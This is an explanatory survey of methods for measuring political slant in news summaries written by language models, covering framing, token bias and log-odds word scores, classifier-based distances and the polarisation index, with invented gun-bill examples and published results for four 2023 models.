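# Political slant in news summaries written by language models: measures of vocabulary, stance and uniformity

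## What political slant in a summary is, and what it is compared with

Political slant is a text's overall lean towards the political left or right. A news summary can be slanted even if every statement in it is true, because the choice of what to keep from the article, how to word it and whose views to report can favour one side. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make these choices for millions of readers.

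A model might shift the news towards one political side, shift it towards the middle, or produce much the same version as every other model. These are separate effects, and a measure built to detect one can miss the others. The result also depends a good deal on what the researcher compares the summary with.

### Where readers meet machine-written summaries

AI summaries reach the most people through search engines. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results and 13% use chatbots to get news. The 60% covers all searches, not just those for news. According to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, Google mostly keeps its AI Overviews off searches about breaking news but does show them to people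 looking for the background to a story. The institute found that 10% of people across the countries it surveys use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 34% of those users ask for summaries.

Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet can also summarise the article a reader has open. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited all three in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. Apple's iPhone software summarises notifications from news apps. Apple switched that feature off for news in January 2025, after complaints from the BBC, and restored it later that year with a warning about errors, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

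In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original article. The rest do so less often, so they have little chance to notice what a summary left out.

### One article, three accurate summaries

Here is a short invented article about a gun bill in an American state:

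> After three years of waiting, families who have lost children to gun violence saw the state senate act on Tuesday. Senators voted 21 to 19 to pass a bill that requires a background check on every private gun sale. Dana Ruiz wept in the gallery. The man who killed her son had bought his pistol from a stranger in a parking lot, without a background check. "This will save some other mother's child," she said. Police chiefs from six cities back the bill. Sellers who skip the check would face a fine of up to $1,000. All 21 Democrats voted for the bill and all 19 Republicans against it. Senator Tom Hale, a Republican, said it would burden law-abiding owners while criminals ignored it. The governor, a Democrat, has promised to sign.

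And here are three summaries of it.

> The families version: A three-year wait ended on Tuesday for families who have lost children to gun violence, when the state senate passed background checks on all private gun sales. Police chiefs from six cities back the bill. "This will save some other mother's child," said Dana Ruiz, who lost her son to a gunman.

> The owners version: Gun owners who sell a firearm privately without a background check would face fines of up to $1,000 under a bill that Democrats pushed through the state senate by two votes on Tuesday. Republican Senator Tom Hale warned that it would burden law-abiding owners while criminals ignored it.

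> The roll-call version reads, "The state senate voted 21 to 19 on Tuesday, along party lines, to require background checks on private gun sales. Police chiefs from six cities back the bill. Senator Tom Hale, a Republican, said it would burden law-abiding owners. The governor has promised to sign it."

The article supports everything in all three summaries, but they differ in which facts they include. The fine appears only in the owners version, and Ruiz only in the families version. They also differ in wording, since a wait that "ended" is good news and a bill that Democrats "pushed through" sounds like an imposition. Finally, they differ in whom they cite. The families version includes only supporters, the owners version quotes only an opponent, and the roll-call version includes some of each.

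In American politics, where Democrats generally favour stricter gun laws and Republicans oppose them, the families version slants left and the owners version slants right. (Who is entitled to apply those labels is a dispute of its own.)

Stance is narrower than slant and means favour or hostility towards a named party, person or policy. The two can differ in political direction. Suppose a summary of the same article ended: "The governor, a Democrat, will sign a bill that lets sellers who dodge the check off with a fine." That sentence is hostile to a Democrat, but it criticises the bill from the left, as too soft. Xia and colleagues therefore scored stance and slant separately. Among the 13,777 articles in their audit, they counted 4,203 with a negative stance towards Republicans but only 2,919 with a left-leaning slant.

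Framing is how an accurate text favours one reading of the facts. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a text may do only some of these. The families version presents the death of children as the problem and the bill as the remedy, while the owners version presents the bill as a problem that harms people who obey the law.

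Entman's example was an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die, although both descriptions were equally true. Entman stressed omission, because readers can hardly weigh a rival interpretation they never see. He also warned that a few opposing facts do not undo a dominant frame. For example, if the families version gave Hale's objection in one last sentence, it would still be a story about bereaved parents whose wait is over.

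A text can be framed without being politically slanted. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example of a BBC story about donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. The human-written summary gave that finding and credited it to a study. A model's summary opened by describing a country "hit by a growing scandal". The word "scandal" adds a judgement, but it doesn't favour the left or the right.

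Factual error is a separate failure. "The senate voted to ban private gun sales" is false whichever side it helps. A complaint about this kind of error led Apple to withdraw its news summaries. 9to5Mac recalls a notification under the BBC's name that falsely claimed Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Some errors do have a political effect. If a summary said the police chiefs predicted that the bill would save children, it would attribute to them a statement that only Ruiz made, and make her hope sound like an official view. Comparing the summary with the article would catch that mistake but would reveal no error in the families version or the owners version, so accuracy studies cannot determine whether summaries are slanted.

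### Three comparisons

Researchers distinguish default summaries, which a model writes with no political instruction, from steered summaries, which it writes after an instruction to take a given political side. Some researchers call the default summary "neutral", which assumes that it has no slant before this has been tested. An instruction to be centrist is also steering. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models four instructions for each article: faithful, centrist, left and right. For an article that already sits in the centre, "faithful" and "centrist" are much the same instruction. For the gun-bill article they differ, because a faithful summary would keep some of the article's sympathy for the families.

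One way to judge a default summary is to check whether it has the same political lean as its source article. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P^3SUM*, did this with a classifier, a program that here labels texts as left, centre or right. They ran it on each article and its summary and recorded any change of label, counting a move from left to centre as one step and from left to right as two. The gun-bill article leans left because it opens with the families, gives Ruiz the most space and leaves Hale until near the end. The families version also leans left, the roll-call version has no lean, and the owners version leans right.

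A researcher can instead have the model write a summary favoring each side and check which of the two its default summary is closer to. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) used this design on 20,344 news articles about five disputed subjects in American politics, including gun control. For the gun-bill article, a model would probably write something like the families version if told to take the Democratic side and something like the owners version if told to take the Republican side. If its default summary were also close to the families version, it would count as slanted toward the Democrats under this comparison. The roll-call version would be roughly midway between the two.

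That second calculation doesn't use the source article directly, so its result can reflect the lean of the articles rather than any slant the model adds. A model that reproduced the lean of every article exactly would write default summaries nearer the Democratic versions if most of the articles leaned left, and nearer the Republican versions if most leaned right.

The remaining comparison is with a human-written summary of the same article. Pastorino and Moosavi checked whether models' summaries contained a frame more often than the BBC's one-sentence summaries of the same stories. If an editor had written the roll-call version, a model that produced either of the other two would have added a frame. The study's test records whether a frame is present but not its direction, so the families version and the owners version would get the same mark.

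The table gives the result for each version of the gun-bill summary, on the assumption that a model produced it by default.

| Default summary | Compared with the source article | Compared with a steered pair | Compared with the editor's roll-call summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families version | Passes: the lean survives | Fails: nearer the Democratic version | Fails: adds a frame |
| Roll-call version | Fails: the lean disappears | Passes: about midway | Passes |
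| Owners version | Fails: the lean reverses | Fails: nearer the Republican version | Fails: adds a frame |

No summary of this article could pass both the comparison with the source and the comparison with the steered pair, because a faithful summary of a partisan article is itself partisan. If the article had been balanced, the roll-call version would have passed both, and the conflict between the two comparisons would not have appeared. None of the three comparisons would show whether different models write alike, since that requires comparing one model's summaries with another's.

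The last column depends on the editor. If the editor had written the families version, the human summary would itself contain a frame, and both the families version and the owners version would pass, because the test doesn't measure which side a frame favours. Liu and colleagues found evidence that human summaries do move away from their articles when they ran their classifier on the reference summaries in two standard collections. In CNN/DM, 57% of the summaries received a different political label from the article, with more moving left (33.8%) than right (23.2%). In XSum, the BBC collection, 60.8% did, with 52% moving right and 8.8% left. Some of this may be classifier noise, since XSum summaries are only one sentence long. Even so, matching human summaries shows only that a model writes like a particular newsroom.

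### Keeping the author's position or removing it

The choice of comparison depends on what a good summary should do, and researchers disagree about that. Liu and colleagues argue that a summary should preserve the author's perspective, and they reject the aim of producing only neutral summaries. The best reason for this view is that a summary stands in for the article. Suppose the gun-bill article were an editorial urging the governor to sign. The roll-call version would get every fact right but still mislead readers into thinking the author had only reported a vote.

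The rival view is that a summary should have no political position, even if the article has one. The best support for this view comes from what readers say they want. The Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* reports that, across 48 markets, 45% of people said they prefer news from sources without a particular point of view, 22% prefer sources that share their own, and 15% prefer to have their views challenged. People mostly wanted the same for others as for themselves. The argument seems strongest for search, where readers may not have chosen the outlet behind a summary and so cannot allow for its politics.

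These are stated preferences about news sources, and people who express them may still read partisan outlets. They were not asked whether a summary of an opinionated article should leave out the opinion. In seven of the 48 markets, however, the largest group favoured sources that share their views.

Removing a position also requires some idea of where the middle is, and Entman's work suggests that the midpoint between two parties may not be the right choice. He observed that before the 1991 war with Iraq, American news coverage presented a real contest between going to war soon and giving sanctions more time. It hardly discussed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because political leaders on neither side were proposing it. Coverage could therefore give both camps equal weight and still stay within the frame they shared. The roll-call version has a similar gap, since it includes supporters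 of the bill and an opponent but nobody who thinks a $1,000 fine is too small to deter anyone.

Keeping the author's position is harder to define when there are several authors. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, studied summaries that combine several articles on one event, and scored 13 models on both ideals. If two of the articles come from left-leaning outlets, one from the centre and one from the right, their measure of "ratio fairness" gives the highest score to a summary that is half left, a quarter centre and a quarter right. "Equal fairness" gives it to a summary with a third of each, so no summary can score perfectly on both. "Neutralisation" is the share of sentences without a positive or negative tone, and a summary could score well on it while giving one side most of the space. The ranking of models also changed with the measure. The Llama 3 family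 did best at matching the input's proportions and its tone towards the people and organisations named most often, while the Gemma 3 family did better at including everyone and every organisation named in the articles.

A summary of a single article can partly avoid this problem by reporting the author's position without adopting it. A summary of the gun-bill article might begin, "In an article sympathetic to the bill's supporters", and then continue like the roll-call version. The reader would learn both the article's slant and Hale's objection. An automatic classifier might well label such a summary centrist and record the article's slant as lost, even though the opening words state it.

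## Vocabulary divergence: which words separate Democratic from Republican summaries

The simplest way to measure how two sets of texts differ is to count words. In the gun-bill example, the families version has "families", "lost" and "children", while the owners version has "fines", "burden" and "law-abiding". With thousands of summaries written for each side, a researcher can count every word in both sets and list the words whose frequencies differ most.

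Vijay and colleagues compiled word lists for four models, comparing Democratic-steered summaries with Republican-steered ones. They placed the default summaries using a separate measure, the polarisation index, which relies on text classifiers.

### The articles and the models

The 20,344 articles came from Google News and date from 2019 to 2024, mostly from 2022 and 2023. Of these, 3,896 were about abortion, 4,214 about gun control and gun rights, 4,238 about healthcare, 4,115 about immigration and 3,881 about LGBTQ+ rights. Average length ranged from about 1,080 words for immigration to about 1,400 for healthcare. In a short version for the 2025 AAAI conference, Vijay and colleagues wrote that they drew on various outlets to balance political viewpoints, but they don't break the articles down by outlet in either version.

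Each model wrote two steered summaries and a default summary of every article, for a total of 244,128 summaries. Average length ranged from 90 to 169 words, depending on the model and the instruction.

The exact prompts appear only in the supplementary material. In one published example, the source article reported hoax calls about shootings at schools in New Mexico. The Democratic-steered summary included a call for stricter gun laws and the words "As a democrat newspaper", so the prompt may have asked the model to write as a partisan newspaper. The Republican-steered summary described the police as taking the threats seriously and looking for the source, and then included a question about whether firearms "should be viewed as threats" in such incidents.

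Both steered summaries start from the same article, so they share its subject and its outlet's lean. Any difference between the two sets must therefore come from the steering, apart from some random variation in what a model writes.

The four models date from 2023 and are long outdated. They were Meta's LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, Vicuna-7B (a chatbot built on LLaMA), and Google's PaLM 2. "7B" means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, a small size even then. The paper sometimes calls the Meta model LLaMA-2, which was a later release. Vijay and colleagues left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, because of the scale of the experiment.

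No one appears to have published a repeat of the word comparison on current models. Researchers who have tested newer models on news have mostly labelled the politics of whole summaries instead of counting words. Their results give some reason not to assume that the old patterns persist. Huang and colleagues gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, so one-third of an even-handed output would lean right. The right-leaning share was between 49.5% and 56.4% for the Llama 3 models, which are successors to the model in the earlier study.

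### The token bias score

A token is the unit that a researcher counts, in this case a single word. For a word t, let p_D(t) be its share of all the words in the Democratic-steered summaries, and p_R(t) its share of all the words in the Republican-steered ones. The token bias score is the difference:

B(t) = p_R(t) − p_D(t)

A positive score marks a word as Republican and a negative score marks it as Democratic. The score uses shares rather than raw counts because the two sets differ in length. LLaMA-7B's Republican-steered summaries averaged 169 words and its Democratic-steered ones 164, so raw counts would make many common words look Republican only because there was more Republican-steered text.

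Suppose a model has summarised many articles about state gun bills, and each steered set contains 100,000 words. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Democratic-steered count | Republican-steered count | B(t), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,950 | 6,100 | +0.150 |
| senate | 1,000 | 1,060 | +0.060 |
| gun | 1,900 | 1,500 | −0.400 |
| law-abiding | 2 | 40 | +0.038 |
| parking | 0 | 3 | +0.003 |

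"Gun" makes up 1.9% of the Democratic-steered text and 1.5% of the Republican-steered text, which gives a score of −0.4 points. That seems reasonable, but the Republican scores look much stranger. "Law-abiding" is twenty times as common in the Republican-steered text, yet it scores only a quarter as high as "the", which is just 2.5% more common there. The top two Republican words by score would be "the" and "senate".

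This happens because subtracting shares tends to give common words larger scores. A word that makes up 6% of a text can gain 0.15 points through a tiny change in style. "Law-abiding" makes up 0.04% of the Republican-steered text, so it could not score more than 0.04 points even if it were absent from the Democratic-steered text.

The same thing happens with real political speech. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) applied the subtraction to US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. The top Democratic word was "to" and the top Republican word was "the". *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) estimated how often members of Congress used two-word phrases in 2015 and 2016. Out of every 100,000 phrases, Republicans said "American people" 327 times and Democrats 205 times. Republicans said "gun violence" 3 times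 and Democrats 74 times. Subtraction gives "American people" the larger gap, 122 against 71, although Democrats were about 25 times as likely as Republicans to say "gun violence".

Favouring common words has some merit, because a small change in a common word's frequency reaches nearly every reader. At 40 uses in 100,000 words, "law-abiding" would appear about once in every 17 summaries of 150 words, so most readers of a single summary would not see it. But the token bias score doesn't distinguish common words with political meaning, such as "gun", from those without any, such as "the".

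A common remedy is to delete function words such as "the" and "of" before counting. Vijay and colleagues probably did this, since their published lists contain no function words, but their description of the method doesn't mention it. Monroe and colleagues object that the problem is the words' frequency rather than their grammar, so after deletion the next most common words take their place. In the invented counts, "senate" would still rank above "law-abiding", and in the real speeches "Senate" came out as a Democratic word for no political reason. Deletion can also remove words that matter. Deleting a standard list of function words would remove "her", which Monroe and colleagues regard as almost certainly political in a debate about abortion.

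### The published word lists

These are the five words with the most extreme scores on each side, in order.

| Issue | Democratic-steered summaries | Republican-steered summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | right, reproductive, access, women, health | mother, provider, advocate, stance, conservative |
| Gun control and rights | gun, strict, violence, control, shooting | find, abide, news, issue, rare |
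| Healthcare | health, access, care, bill, universal | limited, bear, high, politic, cost |
| Immigration | advocate, comprehensive, reform, measure, call | security, fence, american, important, secure |
| LGBTQ+ rights | lgbtq+, right, community, advocate, continue | allow, believe, belief, religious, traditional |

Vijay and colleagues see familiar party arguments in these lists, such as Democratic support for reproductive rights and universal healthcare and Republican support for border security and traditional values. Some of the words split the same way in the Senate speeches that Monroe and colleagues studied, where "women" and "right" were Democratic words and "mother" was a Republican one.

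Other words are harder to explain, especially "find", "abide", "news", "issue" and "rare" on the Republican side of the gun debate. "Abide" may well come from "law-abiding", if the researchers split the compound and reduced each part to its root. "News" could come from a phrase in the prompt like "as a Republican news outlet". These are guesses, because the published list doesn't include the sentences the words came from.

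Ordinary words such as "find" and "issue" may also get positive scores partly because of how the score is calculated. The shares on each side add up to 100%, so the scores of all words add up to zero. If the Democratic gun words, which mostly name the subject ("gun", "control", "violence", "shooting"), take up more of the Democratic-steered text, other words have to take up more of the Republican-steered text.

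A word that looks like noise can have a political source. When Monroe and colleagues listed the words that only one party had used in the abortion debate, "bankruptcy" was among the top Democratic ones. It appeared because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop abortion-clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. A ranked list doesn't show this kind of connection, so identifying it requires checking the sentences in which the word was used.

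Counting single words also splits up the phrases that carry much of the political meaning. "Right" could come from "reproductive rights" or "the right to bear arms". In the AAAI version, Vijay and colleagues say that the models consistently used "affordable care" in Democratic-steered summaries about healthcare, and "free market solutions" and "personal responsibility" in Republican-steered ones. The published Republican list for healthcare contains no word from either of the last two phrases. Counting two-word phrases would help find such expressions, but each phrase would occur less often than the words in it, so subtraction would rank it even lower.

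The table also omits the scores, so a reader can see that "find" came first among the Republican gun words, but not whether it was far ahead of the others or whether all five scored close to zero.

### Log-odds with a prior

A ratio avoids the bias towards common words. In the invented counts, the ratio is 20 for "law-abiding" and about 1.03 for "the". But ratios favour very rare words. "Parking" occurs three times on the Republican side and never on the Democratic side, so its ratio is infinite and it would rank as the most Republican word. In the Senate speeches, Republicans had 5.4 times the Democrats' odds of using "baby" and related words, which makes sense, but 7.4 times the odds of using "April".

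Monroe and colleagues fixed both problems by starting from the assumption that the two sides use each word equally often, then measuring how strong the evidence against that is. They express the assumption as a prior, a set of imaginary counts based on how common each word is in general, and add the same counts to both sides. This pulls the ratio for a rare word towards 1 but has little effect on the ratio for a common word with a large real difference.

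Let y_R and y_D be a word's counts in the two sets, n_R and n_D the total numbers of words, a the word's prior count and A the size of the whole prior. The log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y_R + a) / (n_R + A − y_R − a)] − ln[(y_D + a) / (n_D + A − y_D − a)]

Each fraction is the odds of the word, meaning its count divided by the count of all other words. Taking logarithms makes the scale symmetrical, so a word twenty times as common on the left gets the same score, with a minus sign, as one twenty times as common on the right. The next step is to estimate how uncertain that ratio is:

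variance ≈ 1/(y_R + a) + 1/(y_D + a)

Dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score. Statisticians usually treat a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 as too far from zero to attribute to chance.

For the gun-bill counts, suppose the prior contains 10,000 words in the same proportions as the model's summaries on all subjects. "Law-abiding" makes up one word in 10,000 of those summaries, so the prior adds one use to each party's count. The counts become 41 and 3, and each total becomes 110,000. The Republican odds are 41/109,959 and the Democratic odds are 3/109,997, a ratio of about 13.7 instead of 20. The logarithm of this ratio is about 2.62. Its variance is 1/41 + 1/3, or about 0.36, which gives a standard error of about 0.60. Dividing 2.62 by 0.60 gives a z-score of about 4.4.

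| Word | Prior count | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 600 | +0.02 | +1.4 |
| senate | 50 | +0.06 | +1.3 |
| gun | 30 | −0.24 | −6.9 |
| law-abiding | 1 | +2.62 | +4.4 |
| parking | 1 | +1.39 | +1.2 |

"Law-abiding" is now the leading Republican word, and "gun" is still the leading Democratic one. The other three words all fall short of 1.96.

In the abortion speeches, the prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the twenty most Republican words. Their replacements included "alive", "infant" and "brutal", which are much closer to what Republican senators were arguing.

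The result depends on the size of the prior. If the gun-bill prior had a million words instead of 10,000, the z-score for "law-abiding" would drop from 4.4 to 2.4. Monroe and colleagues chose a prior equal to 500 words per party per day, roughly the average amount each party said on a topic. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) uses a much larger prior, the word counts of all the texts outside the category under study. A researcher who publishes a word list should therefore report the prior too.

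The formula also treats every word as an independent draw, but people and models don't write that way. Forty uses of "law-abiding" in forty summaries are better evidence of a habit than forty uses in five summaries, but both give a z-score of 4.4. If the researcher used no prior and there were no real differences, about 250 words in a vocabulary of 5,000 would still pass the 1.96 threshold by chance.

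A high z-score shows that a word is more common on one side, but not why. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) applies the method to two-word phrases in 145,090 texts by newer models, to find those typical of each model. The top phrases for GLM-4-32B included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", which are clearly stylistic. Those for gpt-oss-20b included "merkle root", a cryptography term that partly reflects what the texts were about. Steered summaries can also differ in both content and style. In the owners version, "fines" reflects a choice of facts, while "pushed through" reflects a choice of wording.

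### Differences that arise by chance

Log-odds scores rank individual words. Gentzkow and colleagues instead wanted a single number to measure how differently two parties speak, and they found that the obvious way to calculate it can be badly wrong.

Partisanship here is the average probability that a listener would assign to a speaker's true party after hearing one phrase. The listener starts at 50%. By the figures for 2015 and 2016, someone who hears "gun violence" should think the speaker is a Democrat with probability 74/(74 + 3), or 96%. Someone who hears "American people" should think the speaker is a Republican with probability 327/(327 + 205), or 61%. The overall figure is an average over everything that both parties say, and 50% means that they speak alike.

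Nobody knows the true rates, only the counts in a limited amount of text. Suppose a model writes two sets of summaries under the same instruction, so the true answer is 50%. Suppose also that each rare phrase occurs twice, in two different summaries, and that each use is equally likely to land in either set. For half of the phrases, both uses will land in the same set by chance, and those phrases will seem to identify the set with certainty. The other half will be split evenly and give 50%. The average is therefore 75%, even though the model wrote both sets in the same way.

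Collecting more text reduces this small-sample bias, but large collections also contain more rare phrases. The congressional data had 287 million spoken phrases, 508,352 of them distinct, and the bias was still severe. Gentzkow and colleagues found that significant bias remained even when they kept only the most common 1% of distinct phrases.

One of their corrections, a leave-out estimator, judges a speaker's phrases using only the counts from everyone else. In the example with two sets of summaries, each use of a phrase would be judged by where the other use landed. That would be the same set half the time, so the average would be 50%, which is correct. Their preferred method is a penalised estimator, which sets a phrase's party difference to zero unless the counts support it strongly enough. It can also allow for other influences on speech, such as the region a politician comes from.

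To check the corrections, they randomly assigned party labels to speakers and repeated the calculation. A sound method should then give about 50%. The uncorrected method gave a result far above 50%, while both corrected methods came close to it.

Without the correction, congressional speech seemed no more partisan in recent years than in the past. The corrected estimates show that the chance of guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–1875, 57% in 1989–1990 and 73% in 2007–2009.

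This bias probably did not put "find" at the top of the Republican gun list. Together the four models wrote about 2.4 million words for each side on guns. If "find" made up 0.2% of both sets, it would occur about 4,700 times in each, and chance would typically separate the two counts by only a hundred or so. Any large gap would more likely be a real difference in style with no clear political meaning. The bias matters more for two-word phrases, smaller collections and scores that add up all the differences. Randomly swapping the labels of the steered summaries and recalculating would show how much of such a score was due to chance.

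### What the word lists leave out

The main limit of the token bias score is that it leaves out default summaries, and better statistics do not change that. Suppose two models write identical steered summaries of the gun-bill article, but by default one writes the roll-call version and the other writes the families version. Their token bias scores would be the same, although only the second model favours one side without being asked.

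The word lists therefore show how a model imitates each party. A model that can reproduce both parties' vocabulary well will produce two very distinct lists, whichever vocabulary it uses by default. In the New Mexico example, the default summary included the claim that the hoax calls "highlight the urgent need for gun control", much like the Democratic-steered summary. This similarity is evidence about the default summary, but it comes from reading the text, not from the token bias score.

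*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared the vocabulary of language models with that of speeches in Congress. Rozado picked 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party and looked for them in policy recommendations and comments on public figures that models wrote without political steering. Every chatbot he tested was closer to the Democrats' usage than to the Republicans'. These texts were not news summaries, so no source article limited what the models could say.

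Rozado also tested two models that he had trained to be left-wing and right-wing. The left-wing one used many more Democratic phrases, but the right-wing one used only slightly more Republican phrases. He suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" and "fiscal year". If so, ordinary writing by an author with no political lean would look somewhat Democratic on this scale.

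A measure based on the language of Congress may also work poorly on other kinds of text. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures against human ratings of 250 television news segments of about 800 words each. A model trained on the phrases of members of Congress predicted the politics of other members well, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), but its correlation with the human ratings of the television segments was only 0.225. The method of Gentzkow and colleagues, using other television news as the comparison, reached 0.819 on 224 of the segments. GPT-4o, which rated each segment as a whole, reached 0.92 on all 250.

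Rozado got a much better result from congressional phrases when he applied them to a million articles from 48 news outlets. Each outlet's balance of Democratic and Republican phrases correlated at 0.80 with ratings of its bias by the organisation AllSides. The two studies used different statistical methods, but the amount of text probably matters too, because a short segment may contain only one or two partisan phrases while an outlet's articles contain thousands. The summaries Vijay and colleagues studied were at most about a fifth as long as the television segments, so word counts are better suited to comparing large sets of summaries than to judging any one of them.

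Comparing summaries with news articles on the same event avoids the mismatch between news and congressional speech. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets with a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet's article on the same event. The models differed significantly in how similar their summaries were to each side's articles. They had been told to write neutral summaries, so the results may not hold for default ones. Similarity also depends on both the wording of a summary and the facts it includes, so a summary could be closer to one outlet's article simply because that article covered more of the same facts.

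## The polarisation index: which side the default summary is nearer

The token bias score leaves out the default summaries. Vijay and colleagues used the polarisation index to compare these with each steered set and see which they resemble more. The index is negative if the default summaries are closer to the Democratic-steered set, and the researchers interpret this as a bias towards the Democrats.

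This requires a way to measure the distance between two large collections of text. They used the accuracy of a classifier.

### Classifier accuracy as a distance

The method comes from *A Murder and Protests, the Capitol Riot, and the Chauvin Trial* (Dutta, Li and colleagues, 2022), a study of American cable news. The researchers collected sentences containing the word "police" from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC transcripts from May 2019 to July 2021, a period that included the murder of George Floyd and the Capitol riot. For each pair of networks, they trained a classifier on 80% of the sentences and tested how often it could identify the network each remaining sentence came from. Each network supplied half of the sentences, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The more the two networks differed in how they talked about the police, the more often the classifier should be right.

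| Networks | Sentences about the police | Randomly chosen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Fox News | 74.8% | 60.4% |
| Fox News and MSNBC | 73.5% | 62.2% |
| CNN and MSNBC | 62.9% | 59.8% |

The random sentences are a control. If Fox News presenters spoke in longer sentences, a classifier could recognise them by length, whatever the subject. On random sentences, the classifier was right about 60% of the time for every pair. When the subject was the police, its accuracy rose by 14 points for CNN and Fox News but by only 3 for CNN and MSNBC. Dutta and colleagues also deleted the speakers' names from the transcripts, because a name such as "HANNITY" would have revealed the network.

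Accuracy shows that two sets of texts differ, but not how they differ. The researchers therefore needed a separate method to find out which network was more favourable to the police. It counted the sentences that implied statements such as "Police protect us".

### Accuracy and total variation distance

For a perfect classifier, the link between accuracy and distance is exact. Suppose a model that follows party instructions only loosely has written 100 default, 100 Democratic-steered and 100 Republican-steered summaries of state gun bills, each resembling one of the three versions of the gun-bill summary. The counts are invented.

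| Version | Default | Democratic-steered | Republican-steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 50 | 62 | 40 |
| Roll-call | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Owners | 10 | 8 | 30 |

The best way to tell Democratic-steered summaries from default ones is to assign each version to the set in which it is more common. The classifier labels every families version "Democratic", which is right 62 times, and the other two versions "default", which is right 40 and 10 times, for a total of 112 correct guesses out of 200, or 56%. For the Republican-steered set, the same strategy gives 50 + 40 + 30 = 120 correct guesses, or 60%.

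Total variation distance measures the gap between the columns directly. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of version x in the two sets, it is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The polarisation index is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Between the default and Democratic-steered sets it is ½ (0.12 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 0.12, and between the default and Republican-steered sets it is 0.20.

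When the two sets are the same size, the strategy above gives

best accuracy = ½ Σ max{p(x), q(x)}

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Over all versions, the averages add up to 1 and the half-gaps add up to TV, so

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV

This gives 56% and 60% again. *Mimic and Classify* (2018), a paper on statistical testing, states the equivalent result that the best possible classifier is wrong with probability ½ − ½ TV.

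Real summaries don't come in only three types, and real classifiers are imperfect. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that the distance is at least twice an ordinary classifier's expected accuracy, minus one. An accuracy of 56% therefore means a distance of at least 0.12, and a better classifier might show that it is larger.

Any measure that subtracts one accuracy from another has this problem. For example, accuracies of 56% and 60% could correspond to true distances of 0.30 and 0.20, which reverses the order, if the Democratic instruction changed the summaries in subtle ways that the classifier missed. A researcher can guard against this by repeating the test with several kinds of classifier and checking that the order stays the same.

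### The index and its sign

Vijay and colleagues write diff(A, B) for a classifier's accuracy in telling set A from set B on a balanced test set. The polarisation index is

P = diff(Democratic, default) − diff(Republican, default)

In the invented example, P is 56% − 60% = −4 percentage points. The classifier is less accurate at telling the default summaries from the Democratic-steered ones than from the Republican-steered ones, so by this measure the default summaries are nearer the Democratic side. A positive P would mean they were nearer the Republican side. Because accuracy runs from about 50% to 100%, P can range from about −50 to +50 points.

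The name "polarisation index" is misleading. Political scientists have used classifier accuracy to measure polarisation in parliaments, where high accuracy means that two parties speak very differently. This index doesn't compare the two parties' summaries with each other, and it involves no voters or readers, so it cannot measure polarisation among the public. P would be zero whether both accuracies were 51% or 95%, even though the party instructions would have barely changed the summaries in the first case and changed them greatly in the second.

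For each model and issue, Vijay and colleagues trained one classifier on default and Democratic-steered summaries and another on default and Republican-steered ones. The classifiers used a sentence transformer, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers tested each classifier by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the summaries into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and rotating until they had tested on every part.

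### The published values

These are the results for the four models from 2023, in percentage points, with the most negative averages first.

| Issue | LLaMA-7B | PaLM 2 | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control and rights | −5.21 | −9.49 | −1.14 | +1.33 | −3.63 |
| Healthcare | −6.14 | −4.14 | −2.83 | +0.75 | −3.09 |
| Abortion | −4.30 | −2.39 | −3.51 | −0.96 | −2.79 |
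| Immigration | −5.66 | −0.89 | −2.95 | −0.79 | −2.57 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.98 | −2.83 | −1.87 | −0.53 | −2.05 |
| Average | −4.86 | −3.95 | −2.46 | −0.04 | −2.83 |

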